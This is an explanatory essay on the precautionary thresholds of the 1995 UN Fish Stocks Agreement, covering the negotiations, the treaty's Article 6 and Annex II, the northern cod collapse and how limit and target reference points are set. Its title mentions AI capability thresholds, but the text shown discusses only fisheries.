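# Precautionary reference points in the UN Fish Stocks Agreement and what they teach about AI capability thresholds

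## Why fisheries bodies fix thresholds in advance

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement is a 1995 treaty on fishing for stocks that no single country controls. A stock is a population of one species that managers treat as a unit, usually because it breeds mostly apart from neighbouring populations. Under the treaty, states that share such a stock should decide in advance how few fish are too few and what they will do if the stock falls that low. States have reasons to put this in a treaty because of who may fish where, how scientists count fish, and why governments that set catch limits one year at a time tend to cut them late.

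### Shared stocks and the bodies that manage them

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles (about 370 km) of its shore. The high seas lie beyond that line. Vessels of any state may fish there, and generally only the state whose flag a vessel flies can police it. Straddling stocks, which include some stocks of cod, hake, squid and jack mackerel, live on both sides of the line. Highly migratory species, such as tunas, swordfish and oceanic sharks, travel through several countries' zones and the high seas between them. Shared stocks of all kinds supply as much as a third of the world's marine catch, according to *The conservation and management of shared fish stocks* (Munro, Van Houtte and Willmann, 2004), a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

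The 1982 convention required states to cooperate over these stocks but gave no procedure for doing so. High-seas fishing grew from about 5 percent of the world's marine catch in the 1970s to more than 10 percent in the 1980s, partly because coastal states were extending their control to 200 miles. Swan's UN guide of November 2024, *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, traces the treaty to the decline in stocks that followed, including the collapse of cod in the northwest Atlantic and pollock in the Bering Sea.

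Most of the cooperation happens in the dozen or so regional fisheries bodies, organizations of states that each set catch limits and other rules for shared stocks in one sea area. *The UNFSA Toolkit*, published by the United Nations, describes them as open to the coastal states of a region and to "distant water fishing nations" whose fleets come from elsewhere.

Fisheries bodies set catch limits in a yearly cycle. Member states report what their vessels caught and how much effort it took, and research ships make survey hauls. Scientists fit a population model to these data to produce a stock assessment, which estimates how many fish there are and how hard the fleets are fishing them. A scientific committee turns the assessment into advice, typically a catch figure for the coming year. Delegates then meet to negotiate the total and each state's share, and adopt a total allowable catch (TAC),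 which the members have to enforce on their own vessels. In 1992, for example, the scientists of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) met on cod in June, and its delegates held their annual meeting in September. By the time a limit takes effect, the data behind it are often a year old or more.

### Biomass, fishing mortality and the growth curve

Biomass (B) is the estimated total weight of a stock, or of its spawning adults. Fishing mortality (F) is the rate at which fishing removes fish, which can be simplified to the share of the biomass caught in a year.

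A stock can support fishing because thinning it leaves more food and room for the survivors, which then add weight faster than natural deaths take it away. Thin it too far and there are too few fish left to add much. The standard textbook version of this idea is the logistic or Schaefer curve. Take an invented stock with an unfished biomass of 1,000 thousand tonnes and a growth rate of 0.4. Its yearly growth, in thousands of tonnes, is

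growth = 0.4 × B × (1 − B/1,000).

A catch equal to the year's growth leaves the biomass unchanged, so the same formula gives the sustainable catch at each biomass.

| Biomass (thousand tonnes) | Yearly growth, or sustainable catch | Fishing mortality that takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 | 75 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 75 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.36 |

The peak of the curve is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that a stock can support indefinitely. Here it is 100 thousand tonnes a year, taken at a biomass of 500 and a fishing mortality of 0.2. A catch of 75 thousand tonnes can be sustained at a biomass of either 250 or 750, but at 250 the fleet has to take three times as large a share of the fish, and the stock is much nearer to collapse.

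Fishing at the peak is also risky. Suppose the fleet takes exactly 100 every year and one bad spawning season pushes the biomass below 500. Growth is now less than the catch, so the stock shrinks further each year. Scientists also can't locate the peak exactly. FAO's *The Development and Diversity of Reference Points* judged that they would rarely be able to estimate the fishing effort that yields MSY more precisely than plus or minus 20 percent.

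### Why yearly bargaining acts late

Suppose the invented stock has fallen to 300 while the catch limit is still 100. A stock that size grows by 84 a year, so a 16 percent cut in the limit would stop the decline. If the members leave the limit alone, the stock falls to about 217 after four years, and they need a 32 percent cut. After seven years it is about 95, and they need to cut the catch by two thirds. In the ninth year the stock runs out. Every member can calculate that waiting makes the necessary cut larger, yet they have several incentives to wait.

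Delegates see only an estimate with a range around it, perhaps 220 to 400, and never the figure of 300 itself. Growth is 96 at the top of that range, where there is hardly a problem, and under 70 at the bottom. The same assessment can therefore support a cut of almost a third or almost no cut, and a delegation with a fleet to protect will favor the reading that supports the smaller cut.

A cut in catch also imposes its costs this season, on crews, processing plants and people with boat loans, while the benefits arrive years later and go to whoever is fishing by then. According to FAO's *The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries and Its Implications for Fishery Research*, governments attended to short-term costs and undervalued long-term benefits, and so seldom applied precautionary measures that fisheries scientists had long recommended.

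When a country conserves a shared stock, part of the benefit goes to other countries. FAO's *The prisoner's dilemma and fisheries* reproduces a small model of this by the mathematician Colin Clark. We can apply it to the invented stock at a biomass of 500, assuming each thousand tonnes of fish earns a profit of 1. To a government that discounts future income at 5 percent a year, a permanent catch of 100 is worth 2,000 today (100 divided by 0.05), while stripping the stock at once earns 500. If two states share the stock and both conserve it, they get 1,000 each, so each does well to hold back if it trusts the other. But a state that holds back while its neighbour strips the stock gets nothing, and if both strip it they get 250 each, so a government that distrusts its neighbour will strip the stock. In this example, once more than four states share the stock, each one's part of the conserved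 catch is worth less than the 500 it could take alone, and even a government that trusts all the others does better by stripping it. With ten states, each part is worth only 200.

The model is crude because it assumes that one fleet can empty the sea before the others react, and that the last fish costs no more to catch than the first. Real delegations usually want something smaller, such as another year or two at the old limit while others cut. But the incentive still favors overfishing, and the evidence supports the model fairly well. Munro and colleagues concluded that states which manage a shared stock separately almost always overfish it. One case study cited by FAO estimated that poor cooperation over the hake shared by Angola, Namibia and South Africa lost them about a quarter of the potential net economic benefit.

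Finally, uncertainty favours the status quo. If delegates fail to agree on a cut, fishing continues much as before. Those who want the cut must prove their case, so opponents need only show that it is uncertain, which in fisheries it always is. The biologist John Gulland had complained of this by 1983, writing in a passage quoted by FAO that imperfect knowledge "should not be an excuse for postponing action".

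### Northern cod, 1977–1992

The northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador is the best-known case of acting late. In the century before 1950, it yielded about 250,000 tonnes a year. European trawler fleets then drove the catch up to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock collapsed. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, harvestable biomass fell by 82 percent between 1962 and 1977.

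Canada declared a 200-mile zone on 1 January 1977. On average, only 3 to 5 percent of the northern cod stock was outside the zone at any time, so Canada managed the whole stock. Its scientists aimed for a fishing rate called F0.1, at which an extra unit of fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch as the first unit did. For cod, that meant taking about 20 percent of the fishable stock each year. The scientists believed the fleet was keeping to this rate, and the catch limit roughly doubled in six years. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, gives the figures, here in thousands of tonnes.

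| Year | Catch limit | Actual catch, all countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |
| 1992 | 120 | closed in July |

A review panel under Leslie Harris reported in February 1990 that scientists had misjudged the fishing rate for northern cod, and that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the target. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, blamed short data series, misreported catches and too much faith in the strategy. Commercial catch rates were especially misleading, because a trawler with better equipment, working the dense shoals where cod gather to spawn, can keep filling its nets while the stock shrinks. Inshore fishermen with fixed gear could not do this. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, and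 they said openly that something was wrong.

By January 1989 the government's scientists had seen the error and advised that keeping to F0.1 would require a limit of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set 235,000, a level meant to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". A year later the Harris panel estimated fishing mortality at 0.45 or higher, a rate that removes roughly a third of the fish in a year, and urged a cut to 0.30 at once and to 0.20 as soon as feasible. The minister accepted the panel's principles but declined to reduce the 1990 limit any further because of the hardship it would cause. In 1991 the fleets caught far less than the limit allowed, so it barely restrained fishing.

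European Community vessels kept fishing beyond Canada's 200-mile line despite a NAFO moratorium there. The Community argued that the moratorium made no sense while Canada was fishing the same stock on its own side, and each party could use the other's fishing to justify its own.

In February 1992 the minister cut that year's catch limit from 185,000 tonnes to 120,000. In June NAFO's scientists put the F0.1 catch at 50,000 tonnes, and on 2 July Canada closed the fishery. Emery reports that the spawning biomass was then between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million thirty years earlier. About 30,000 people lost their jobs (Forward, 2026, *In cod we trust*).

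The minister expected the northern cod closure to last two years. The Government of Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992) attributed the decline "primarily to ecological factors", chiefly cold water and ice. Researchers have argued about the cause ever since. Schrank and Roy (2013), in *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*, found that some blamed overfishing alone, some a shift in the ocean climate, and others both. The dispute matters less for setting a catch limit than it may seem, because a stock with few spawners left can withstand less fishing regardless of what caused the decline.

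The northern cod closure lasted 32 years. In June 2026 the Government of Canada, in *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), placed the stock in its "healthy zone" for the first time since 1992 and raised the catch limit to 59,000 tonnes. *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, a campaign leaflet, objects that Canada had lowered the benchmark and that the current spawning biomass of about 540,000 tonnes would still count as critical under the old one of about 790,000.

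Cod is an imperfect example of bargaining between states, because one government held nearly all of the stock and could have made most of the cut in catches alone. That government still delayed, and a dozen governments that need one another's consent have more reasons to delay.

### What a threshold agreed in advance is meant to change

Canada had a target for its northern cod fishery in 1989, but it had not committed in advance to what it would do when the fishery missed it, so the minister could reweigh the target against the jobs at stake. Schrank and Roy note that Canada did not give northern cod a limit reference point until 2009. A limit reference point is a biomass that marks the danger boundary.

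Agreeing on a threshold and a response in advance lets members argue about acceptable harm before a crisis. FAO warned that such negotiations are unlikely to go "easily or rationally" during one, and advised holding them before stocks are damaged. Early agreement also makes cutting the catch the default. Once the stock estimate crosses the threshold, members have already promised the cut, and a state that wants to keep fishing has to justify doing so. For this purpose, a simple threshold can be better than an exact one. FAO concluded from the history of fisheries management that a clear and indisputable basis for action matters more than a claim to precision.

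Fixing thresholds in advance has limits. The Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to decide their response beforehand, but states choose what that response is and must carry it out themselves. A threshold is also only as reliable as the estimate that managers compare with it. Through most of the 1980s, the cod assessments were so optimistic that a biomass limit might well not have been triggered. A limit would have been most likely to help in 1989, when the scientists had corrected their figures and the government hesitated.

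States first have to agree to the principle. Scientists then propose thresholds, using a full assessment where the data allow one and borrowed values where they do not. Next, someone has to write a harvest control rule, which ties the catch to the stock estimate, and test it in simulation before fleets depend on it. A regional body then has to adopt the rule. Finally, both its members and the states that never joined have to obey the rule in the first year that it requires them to give something up.

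## What states agreed in 1993–1995, clause by clause

The negotiators of the 1982 Law of the Sea convention tried to settle how states should manage fishing on the high seas, failed, and left the problem to the states fishing in each region. A decade later the UN General Assembly called a conference to try again. It met in New York six times between April 1993 and August 1995 under Satya Nandan, a Fijian diplomat who had helped negotiate the 1982 convention. Delegates soon agreed that shared stocks needed more caution, but they disagreed about whether to make caution a legal duty, where the duty should apply, and whether it would lead to fishery closures.

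### Coastal states and distant-water fleets

Coastal states wanted a binding treaty with minimum standards for every regional fisheries body. They argued that nobody could act against a state that ignored voluntary rules, and that governments that rejected a standard in New York would not accept it later in a regional body. In July 1993 Argentina, Canada, Chile, Iceland and New Zealand submitted a complete text, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Conservation and Management of Straddling Fish Stocks* (1993). Its second annex provided for thresholds that would trigger a response chosen beforehand, "automatically to avoid delays in decision-making". It also provided for moratoria, under which a fishery would close completely and automatically if the stock's total allowable catch fell below a set figure.

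The draft was weaker than this annex suggests. Its main text required parties to apply precautionary measures "such as those" in the annex, so the thresholds were examples that parties did not have to adopt. It also covered only the high seas, so the coastal states were proposing triggers for foreign fleets but not for their own. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, gives the fullest account of these arguments in its *Summary report, 14–31 March 1994* (1994). It records the United States complaining that the supporters of a binding text were "negotiating a treaty that will only apply to others".

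The states with distant-water fleets included China, Japan, South Korea, Poland and the members of the European Community. According to FAO's *Conference Sessions*, they preferred a declaration or a General Assembly resolution to a treaty. They argued that fisheries differ too much for uniform measures, and that governments would compromise less if the result bound them. They also argued on biological grounds that a stock that crosses the 200-mile line is still one stock, so any rule for ships outside the line should apply to the coastal fleet inside it.

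Distant-water states feared a moratorium most. The precautionary principle came from pollution law, where it could justify banning a substance before anyone had proved that it did harm. Applied to fishing, it might let coastal states close a fishery because nobody could prove it safe. A recent precedent was the General Assembly's December 1989 resolution, which recommended a worldwide moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing by June 1992. A region could be exempted only if the parties concerned took effective conservation measures based on a sound joint analysis. But distant-water states also cited the resolution in their own favor, as evidence that a non-binding text could get results.

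### The two FAO papers of January 1994

Delegates at the July 1993 session could not agree on a precautionary "principle", but they did agree that fisheries needed a precautionary "approach". They asked FAO for two papers, one on precaution and one on reference points. Serge Garcia, a director in FAO's fisheries department, wrote the first, *The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries with Reference to Straddling Fish Stocks* (1994). Garcia explained that many countries equated the principle with a moratorium, whereas the approach took account of the cost of measures and allowed them to differ between fisheries.

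Garcia based his case for moderation on two possible mistakes. Managers may fail to act when they should, which harms the stock, or act when they need not, which harms the fishing industry. In both cases the biological effects are usually reversible, but an industry that loses its market may not get it back. Since bad fisheries management was "unlikely to threaten the future of humanity", Garcia thought radical versions of the principle would rarely be justified.

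Garcia's position on triggers, however, was close to that of the coastal states. The paper recommended thresholds tied to actions that states would agree beforehand and that would be "automatically implemented" when a stock approached or entered a critical state. A footnote added that a moratorium was only one such action. If states set their thresholds cautiously and had nearly up-to-date data, they could instead use seasonal closures, changes in fishing patterns or a large cut in fishing effort. A state could now accept a trigger without accepting that it would close the fishery, whereas the 1993 draft had joined the two.

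The second paper, FAO's *Reference points for fisheries management* (1994), supplied the vocabulary. FAO later said the paper proposed the limit reference point as a practical way to define how far states may exploit a stock.

### The working groups of March 1994

Two working groups considered the papers. The group on the precautionary approach met on 16–18 March under Andrés Couve of Chile, and the group on reference points met on 21–23 March under Andrew Rosenberg of the United States (United Nations, 1994).

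In Couve's group, a distant-water state wanted any mention of a moratorium to come with qualifying conditions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a coastal state offered to write "zero quotas" instead, which would also have closed the fishery. When the United States circulated its own wording, the distant-water delegates found both thresholds and moratoria unacceptable. By the second meeting, one of them no longer opposed thresholds as such but wanted states to have discretion to set them case by case and species by species. Couve revised the text twice without satisfying everyone, and the group sent the second revision, with some changes, to the full conference as a "proposal".

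Rosenberg's group, made up of scientists and technical staff, got further. It built a six-page draft from the submissions of six delegations and two campaign groups. Most members accepted the draft, but Chile rejected a paragraph that treated a stock as one unit throughout its range, because it wanted coastal states to have stronger rights over straddling stocks.

This group also had to decide how to treat maximum sustainable yield (MSY). The 1982 convention requires states to keep stocks at levels that can produce it, and many managers had made it their target. FAO told the conference that, given imperfect knowledge of fish populations, MSY was "neither efficient nor safe" as a target, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin put it. One delegate wanted to keep MSY only as a philosophical idea. But the conference had a mandate to implement the 1982 convention, and Nandan reminded the group that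 it had to deal with MSY as that convention defined it.

The final treaty kept MSY but changed its use. Annex II treats the fishing rate that produces MSY as the minimum standard for a limit, so that managers stay below a rate they once aimed for. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin called this a significant step forward. The dispute made delegates wary of writing in another reference point that later science might make outdated, which is probably one reason the annex contains no figures.

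### From the Chair's text to the treaty

On the last day of the March session, Nandan issued a revised text. It left out moratoria, which met the main objection of the distant-water states, but it used "shall" where the earlier version had "should". It also required states to carry out recovery plans "immediately" if a stock passed its reference points. An annex reduced the Rosenberg group's six pages to five paragraphs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin called them "watered-down" and complained that they blurred the difference between targets and limits. The annex that states finally adopted has seven paragraphs and defines the two separately, so that criticism doesn't apply to it.

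In August 1994 Nandan recast the text as a draft treaty. Coastal states said the text had been softened too much, while distant-water states found it more balanced than the last version but still objected to a treaty. The distant-water states gave way in the spring of 1995, at a session that opened amid a dispute between Canada and Spain over fishing in the northwest Atlantic. The European Community said it would be flexible, and Japan said it would accept a binding agreement, though it preferred a non-binding one. Some delegations then tried to make the annexes voluntary. The United States led the opposition, arguing that the agreement would have "real teeth" only if the annexes were mandatory, and the conference made them an integral part of the treaty.

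The thresholds were nearly settled by the last session, with Article 6, on precaution, close to its final form in a draft that the United Nations (1995) circulated on 19 July. Delegates spent most of their time debating whether inspectors from one state could board another state's vessels on the high seas. They also argued over how many ratifications the treaty should need. Distant-water and some Latin American states wanted 40, other coastal states wanted 20, and the conference chose 30.

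The conference adopted the treaty by consensus on 4 August 1995. When it opened for signature on 4 December, 25 states signed. China, Japan, South Korea, Poland and the European Community did not sign that day. Nandan asked people not to read delays as a lack of support, and the Community said its internal procedures were incomplete. The treaty came into force in December 2001.

The table compares the coastal states' draft with the treaty text that the United Nations (1995) published.

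| | Coastal states' draft, July 1993 | Fish Stocks Agreement, August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Response at a threshold | Agreed action follows "automatically" | States must take the agreed action "without delay" |
| Moratorium | Automatic when the catch limit falls below a set figure | Not mentioned in Article 6 or Annex II |
| Fishing subsidies | Stop when catches, catch rates or fish sizes decline | Not mentioned in Article 6 or Annex II |
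| Status of thresholds | Examples of suitable measures | A duty for every stock the treaty covers |
| Area | High seas only | High seas and national waters |

The coastal states lost the automatic response and the moratorium, but gained a duty where their own draft had offered a list of options. The distant-water states had to accept a binding treaty, but it also applies in the coastal states' waters and lets states choose how to respond when a threshold is crossed.

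### Article 6, paragraphs 1 to 5

Article 6(1) requires states to apply the precautionary approach "widely" to straddling and highly migratory stocks. Under Article 6(2), states must be more cautious when information is "uncertain, unreliable or inadequate", and they may not use a lack of adequate scientific information as a reason for postponing or failing to take conservation measures.

Article 6(2) grew out of Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration but is stricter. Principle 15 applies only "where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage", covers only "cost-effective" measures, and asks states to act according to their capabilities. A distant-water state in Couve's group had asked for the exact wording of Principle 15, but Article 6(2) has none of these three qualifications. A form of the capabilities qualification remains in Article 3, which requires states to give due consideration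 to the capacities of developing countries within their own waters.

In 1989, Canada's minister set the northern cod limit far above the scientific advice, partly to save jobs. If Article 6(2) had existed then, doubts about the new assessment would have been a reason for a lower limit. But Article 6(2) does not say how much lower, and a government can still cite jobs, because Article 6(3)(c) lists "socio-economic conditions" among the things states must take into account, along with uncertainty about the size and productivity of the stock.

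The central duty, in Article 6(3)(b), requires states to use the best scientific information available to determine reference points for each stock "and the action to be taken if they are exceeded". States therefore have to decide on the threshold and the response together, before they need either. The paragraph sets no deadline for these decisions.

Under Article 6(4), when a stock or fishery approaches a reference point, states must take measures to ensure that it does not go past. If it does, they must, "without delay", take the action they chose under Article 6(3)(b) to restore the stock. States that never agreed on an action are in breach of Article 6(3)(b), but they have no definite action to carry out under Article 6(4).

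Article 6(4) is also worded more broadly than it needs to be, because it refers to reference points in general. Read literally, it would require a fleet that overshot its target by a little in one year to start restoring the stock. Annex II points to a milder reading, since it requires only that fisheries do not exceed their targets "on average".

Article 6(5) applies before a stock reaches any threshold. If the status of a stock is "of concern", states must monitor it more closely and regularly revise their measures as new information comes in. The treaty does not define "of concern". Article 6 also covers new fisheries and emergencies. The emergency paragraph, 6(7), applies to natural events as well as to fishing. If a cold spell harms a stock, for instance, states must prevent fishing from making the harm worse.

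### National waters

Most of the treaty applies only on the high seas, but Article 3 extends Articles 6 and 7 to straddling and highly migratory stocks inside national waters. Without Article 3, Article 6 would have covered only the small part of the northern cod stock that swam beyond Canada's zone. The treaty does not cover stocks that live entirely within one country's waters.

Article 7 requires the measures on both sides of the 200-mile line to be "compatible", so that together they conserve the whole stock. In return, coastal states got a rule that high-seas measures must not undermine those they have adopted for the same stock under the 1982 convention. States must also consider how far each of them depends on the stock, and how much of it lives and is fished on each side of the line.

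### Annex II, paragraphs 1 to 5

Annex II is titled "Guidelines", but under Article 6(3)(b) states "shall" apply it. The annex itself uses both "shall", which normally creates a duty in a treaty, and "should", which normally makes a recommendation.

| Provision | Verb | What states are to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3)(b) | shall | Determine reference points for each stock, and the action that follows |
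| Article 6(4) | shall | Take that action "without delay" once past a reference point |
| Annex II, paragraph 2 | should | Use both limit and target reference points |
| Annex II, paragraph 3 | should | Make reference points specific to each stock |
| Annex II, paragraph 4 | shall | Use reference points to trigger pre-agreed action |
| Annex II, paragraph 5 | shall | Keep the risk of exceeding a limit "very low" |
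| Annex II, paragraph 5 | should | Start recovery action when a stock is below its limit or at risk of falling below it |
| Annex II, paragraph 5 | shall | Keep fisheries from exceeding their targets on average |

Paragraph 1 defines a precautionary reference point as "an estimated value derived through an agreed scientific procedure" that can guide management. States therefore have to agree on the method as well as the number, which makes it harder for a government to reject the number later because it dislikes it. Paragraph 2 distinguishes limits, which are meant to keep fishing within safe biological bounds, from targets, which serve the managers' chosen objectives. Under paragraph 3, reference points should reflect each stock's ability to reproduce and recover, how fleets fish it, what else kills the fish, and the main uncertainties.

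Under paragraph 4, reference points "shall be used to trigger pre-agreed conservation and management action", and management strategies must include measures that states can take as a stock approaches those points. This is recognizably the trigger that coastal states proposed in 1993, but without the word "automatically", so a government or regional body still has to act.

Paragraph 5 of the annex says that recovery action "should be initiated" when a stock falls below its limit, whereas Article 6(4) says that states "shall" act without delay. A government that wants to delay could quote the annex. The better reading is that the duty in Article 6(4) stands, because the annex and the articles belong to one treaty and paragraph 4 of the annex uses "shall" for the trigger. The "should" in paragraph 5 still makes sense, because that paragraph also covers a stock that is merely at risk of falling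 below its limit, when states may not yet have passed any reference point.

The remaining two paragraphs cover the MSY standard and provisional values for stocks with poor data. States can revise the annex more easily than the articles. Under Article 48, a revision based on scientific and technical considerations takes effect as soon as a meeting of the parties adopts it by consensus, unless they choose another date. If one party blocks consensus, the ordinary amendment procedure applies. An amendment normally needs ratification by two thirds of the parties, and then binds only those that have ratified it. The quicker route therefore suits corrections that everyone accepts, but is much less useful for tightening a standard that some fishing states would rather keep loose.

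### What the treaty leaves open

The treaty does not specify what action states must agree on. Article 6(4) requires only that the action restore the stock, so very different measures can comply. Suppose states had set a limit of 350 thousand tonnes for the invented stock of the previous section, and the stock had fallen to 300 under a catch limit of 100. Cutting the catch limit to 90 would not meet this requirement, because the stock would keep shrinking. Cutting it to 80 would meet it, but the stock would take about 17 years to return to 500, the biomass that produces MSY. Recovery would take four years with a catch of 40 and three with the fishery closed. The treaty sets no deadline for recovery, so states that want to protect their fleets can agree on the cut to 80 and still claim to comply.

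The agreement also gives no number for a "very low" risk and no period over which to measure it, and without a period the term means little. If a stock has a 5 percent chance of crossing the limit each year, and each year is independent of the last, it has a 64 percent chance of crossing the limit at least once in 20 years. At 1 percent a year, the chance is 18 percent. Bad years for fish tend to come in runs, so the real figures would differ.

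The treaty also doesn't say who decides that a stock has crossed a threshold. Annex II calls for an agreed procedure for deriving a reference point, but provides none for judging a stock against it. If the scientists' range for a stock spans the limit, delegations can disagree about whether the stock has crossed it. Articles 9 and 10 require states to obtain scientific advice through their regional bodies and to agree on procedures that allow timely decisions. Each body must work out whether the scientists' estimate is final or needs the delegates' acceptance. Where acceptance requires consensus, any member can delay the finding. Garcia had warned the conference in writing that consensus produces ineffective agreement "at the level of the lowest common denominator".

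A state that believes others are ignoring a threshold can take the dispute to a court or tribunal, though the case may well outlast several fishing seasons. It has less recourse against a coastal state, because Article 32 carries over an exemption in the 1982 convention that lets coastal states refuse compulsory settlement of disputes about their rights over the fish in their own zones.

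## Setting limits and targets for a well-studied stock

The Fish Stocks Agreement leaves almost every number to the states that share a stock. If they have a long run of catch records, regular surveys and a working population model, their scientists can calculate several possible limits and targets, and the states must choose among them. They must also decide how much risk of crossing the limit they will accept, because stocks naturally vary so much that no catch limit can eliminate that risk.

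### Biomass or fishing mortality

A limit can apply to how many fish are left or to how fast fleets are taking them. In 1999 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), the regional body for tuna and swordfish, had a group of scientists meet in Dublin to study this choice. In the group's report, ICCAT (2000), a stock is "overfished" when its biomass is too low, and "overfishing" occurs when fishing mortality is too high.

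Overfishing can happen without a stock being overfished, and vice versa. The hypothetical stock from the earlier sections produces its MSY at a biomass of 500 thousand tonnes and a fishing mortality of 0.2. If its biomass is 750 thousand tonnes and fishing mortality is 0.3, the fleets catch 225 thousand tonnes in a year while natural growth adds only 75 thousand, which is overfishing even though the stock is still large. If its biomass is 150 thousand tonnes and fishing mortality is 0.1, the fleets catch 15 thousand tonnes while natural growth adds 51 thousand, so the stock is overfished but recovering.

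The Dublin group wanted reference points of both kinds, but thought the most important pair was a target for fishing mortality and a limit for biomass. Managers can influence fishing mortality through catch limits. They have less control over biomass, which also depends on spawning success and so will fluctuate around any target they choose. A biomass limit is still useful because it marks a dangerously small stock, whatever made it small. For northern cod in the 1980s, Canada had a fishing mortality target but no biomass limit.

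### Where the biomass limit lies

The main danger for a small stock is that too few adults remain to produce a normal number of young fish. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on northeast Atlantic stocks, therefore bases its biomass limit (Blim) on recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock each year. Where the data allow, its scientists plot past recruitment against spawning biomass and fit a line that rises from zero and then goes flat. Blim is the biomass at which the line flattens. For one hake stock, ICES (2025) put it at 61,563 tonnes of spawning females.

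For many stocks, recruitment varies too much for a bend to be visible. Scientists may then use a low biomass that still produced a normal number of young, or a fixed share of the biomass the stock would have without fishing. Tuna bodies and several governments use fixed shares as their standard method. In 2022 an ICES workshop compared their rules, which we can apply to the invented stock, whose unfished biomass is 1,000.

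| Who uses the limit | Biomass limit | On the invented stock (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Pacific tuna commission | About 7% of unfished biomass, where recruitment has halved | 67 |
| Western Pacific tuna commission | 20% of unfished biomass | 200 |
| ICCAT, in most cases | 40% of the biomass that produces MSY | 200 |
| Canada, by default | 40% of the biomass that produces MSY | 200 |
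| United States, typically | 50% of the biomass that produces MSY | 250 |
| New Zealand, "soft" limit | 50% of the biomass that produces MSY, or 20% of unfished biomass if higher | 250 |

The highest of these limits is almost four times the lowest. Some variation makes sense, because species differ in how well they breed at low numbers. But Rishi Sharma, who presented the tuna comparison to the ICES workshop, judged that ICES itself had set Blim too low for more than half the stocks examined.

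Countries also respond differently when a stock falls below its limit. Canada's default is to aim for no fishing. The Dublin group wrote that the stock might instead need a rebuilding plan with a deadline, and that the fishery need not close. New Zealand has a second, "hard" limit, never less than a tenth of unfished biomass, below which managers should consider closure. A high limit with a mild response may therefore protect a stock no better than a low limit with a severe one. The examples below use a limit of 200 for the invented stock.

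### Maximum sustainable yield as a limit or a target

The treaty is more specific about fishing mortality. Under paragraph 7 of Annex II to the UN's *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995), states "should" regard FMSY, the fishing mortality that produces MSY, as a minimum standard for limits, so they may choose a stricter limit but not a looser one. For the invented stock, where FMSY is 0.2, a limit of 0.15 would comply and a limit of 0.25 would not. If a stock is not overfished, the wording changes to "shall", and states must keep fishing mortality at or below FMSY and biomass above a threshold defined beforehand. If the stock is overfished, the biomass that produces MSY "can serve as a rebuilding target".

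Under paragraph 5, the risk of exceeding a limit must be very low. A fleet that aims for exactly 0.2 will overshoot in about half of all years, so managers have to aim lower, by an amount that depends on how precise their data are. FAO illustrated this with managers who accept a 10 percent chance of exceeding FMSY. On the invented stock, they could aim for 0.16 if their estimate of fishing mortality had a typical error of 20 percent, but only for 0.13 if the error were 40 percent. With the better data, the fleets would catch about 96 thousand tonnes a year in the long run instead of 89 thousand, a gain of 7 thousand tonnes a year.

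The Dublin group read the objectives of ICCAT's founding convention as implying that FMSY was the target, which potentially conflicted with paragraph 7.

The argument for making FMSY a target is that it gives the largest long-term catch, which was the purpose of the convention, and a lower rate would yield less. The Dublin group also knew of no stock that had collapsed while fishing mortality stayed near FMSY for a long period. But the group found very few fisheries that had kept to FMSY for long, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Of the 15 ICCAT stocks it could classify, ten were being fished above that rate. Only five ICCAT stocks had catch limits at the time, though, so this doesn't show that a properly enforced target would have failed.

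One reason to treat FMSY as a limit is that managers can only aim at their estimate of it, and if the estimate is too high, the actual fishing rate may be unsustainable. The Dublin group was unsure whether tuna data were good enough to avoid this. A run of poor spawning years adds to the danger, because a fleet then has to fish above FMSY to catch the predicted MSY. FAO noted that stocks fished above FMSY fluctuate more and take longer to recover.

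Aiming for a lower fishing mortality reduces the long-term catch surprisingly little. If the fleets fished the invented stock at 0.15 instead of 0.2, its biomass would settle at 625, which is 25 percent higher, and the yearly catch at 94, which is 6 percent lower. The trade-off is even better in more detailed models. Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, simulated four European stocks and found that cutting fishing mortality to between half and two thirds of the ICES value would reduce long-term catches by only about 5 percent and raise spawning biomass by between 20 and 80 percent.

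The short-term loss of catch is much larger. If the invented stock is at 500 and managers lower the rate from 0.2 to 0.15 in one year, the catch falls from 100 to 75, and crews have to wait for the stock to grow before they regain most of the lost catch. Winker and colleagues suggest phasing in such cuts. The evidence favors paragraph 7's position on where a fishery should end up, and the serious objection is to the catch lost during the transition.

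Regional bodies took some time to respond. ICES's *Working Group on Precautionary Approach Terminology* (2001) recorded that ICCAT had not yet decided which reference points to treat as limits and was planning simulations for each stock. Scientists at NAFO, the northwest Atlantic body, had taken paragraph 7 literally and used FMSY as the limit, but NAFO's member governments debated this in May 1999 and adopted no position. ICES scientists had chosen a much higher limit, close to the fishing rate that would eventually wipe out a stock, and advised staying at 61 to 72 percent of that limit. For the invented stock, the rate that would wipe it out is 0.4, so the advice would have permitted a rate of 0.24 to 0.29, still above FMSY.

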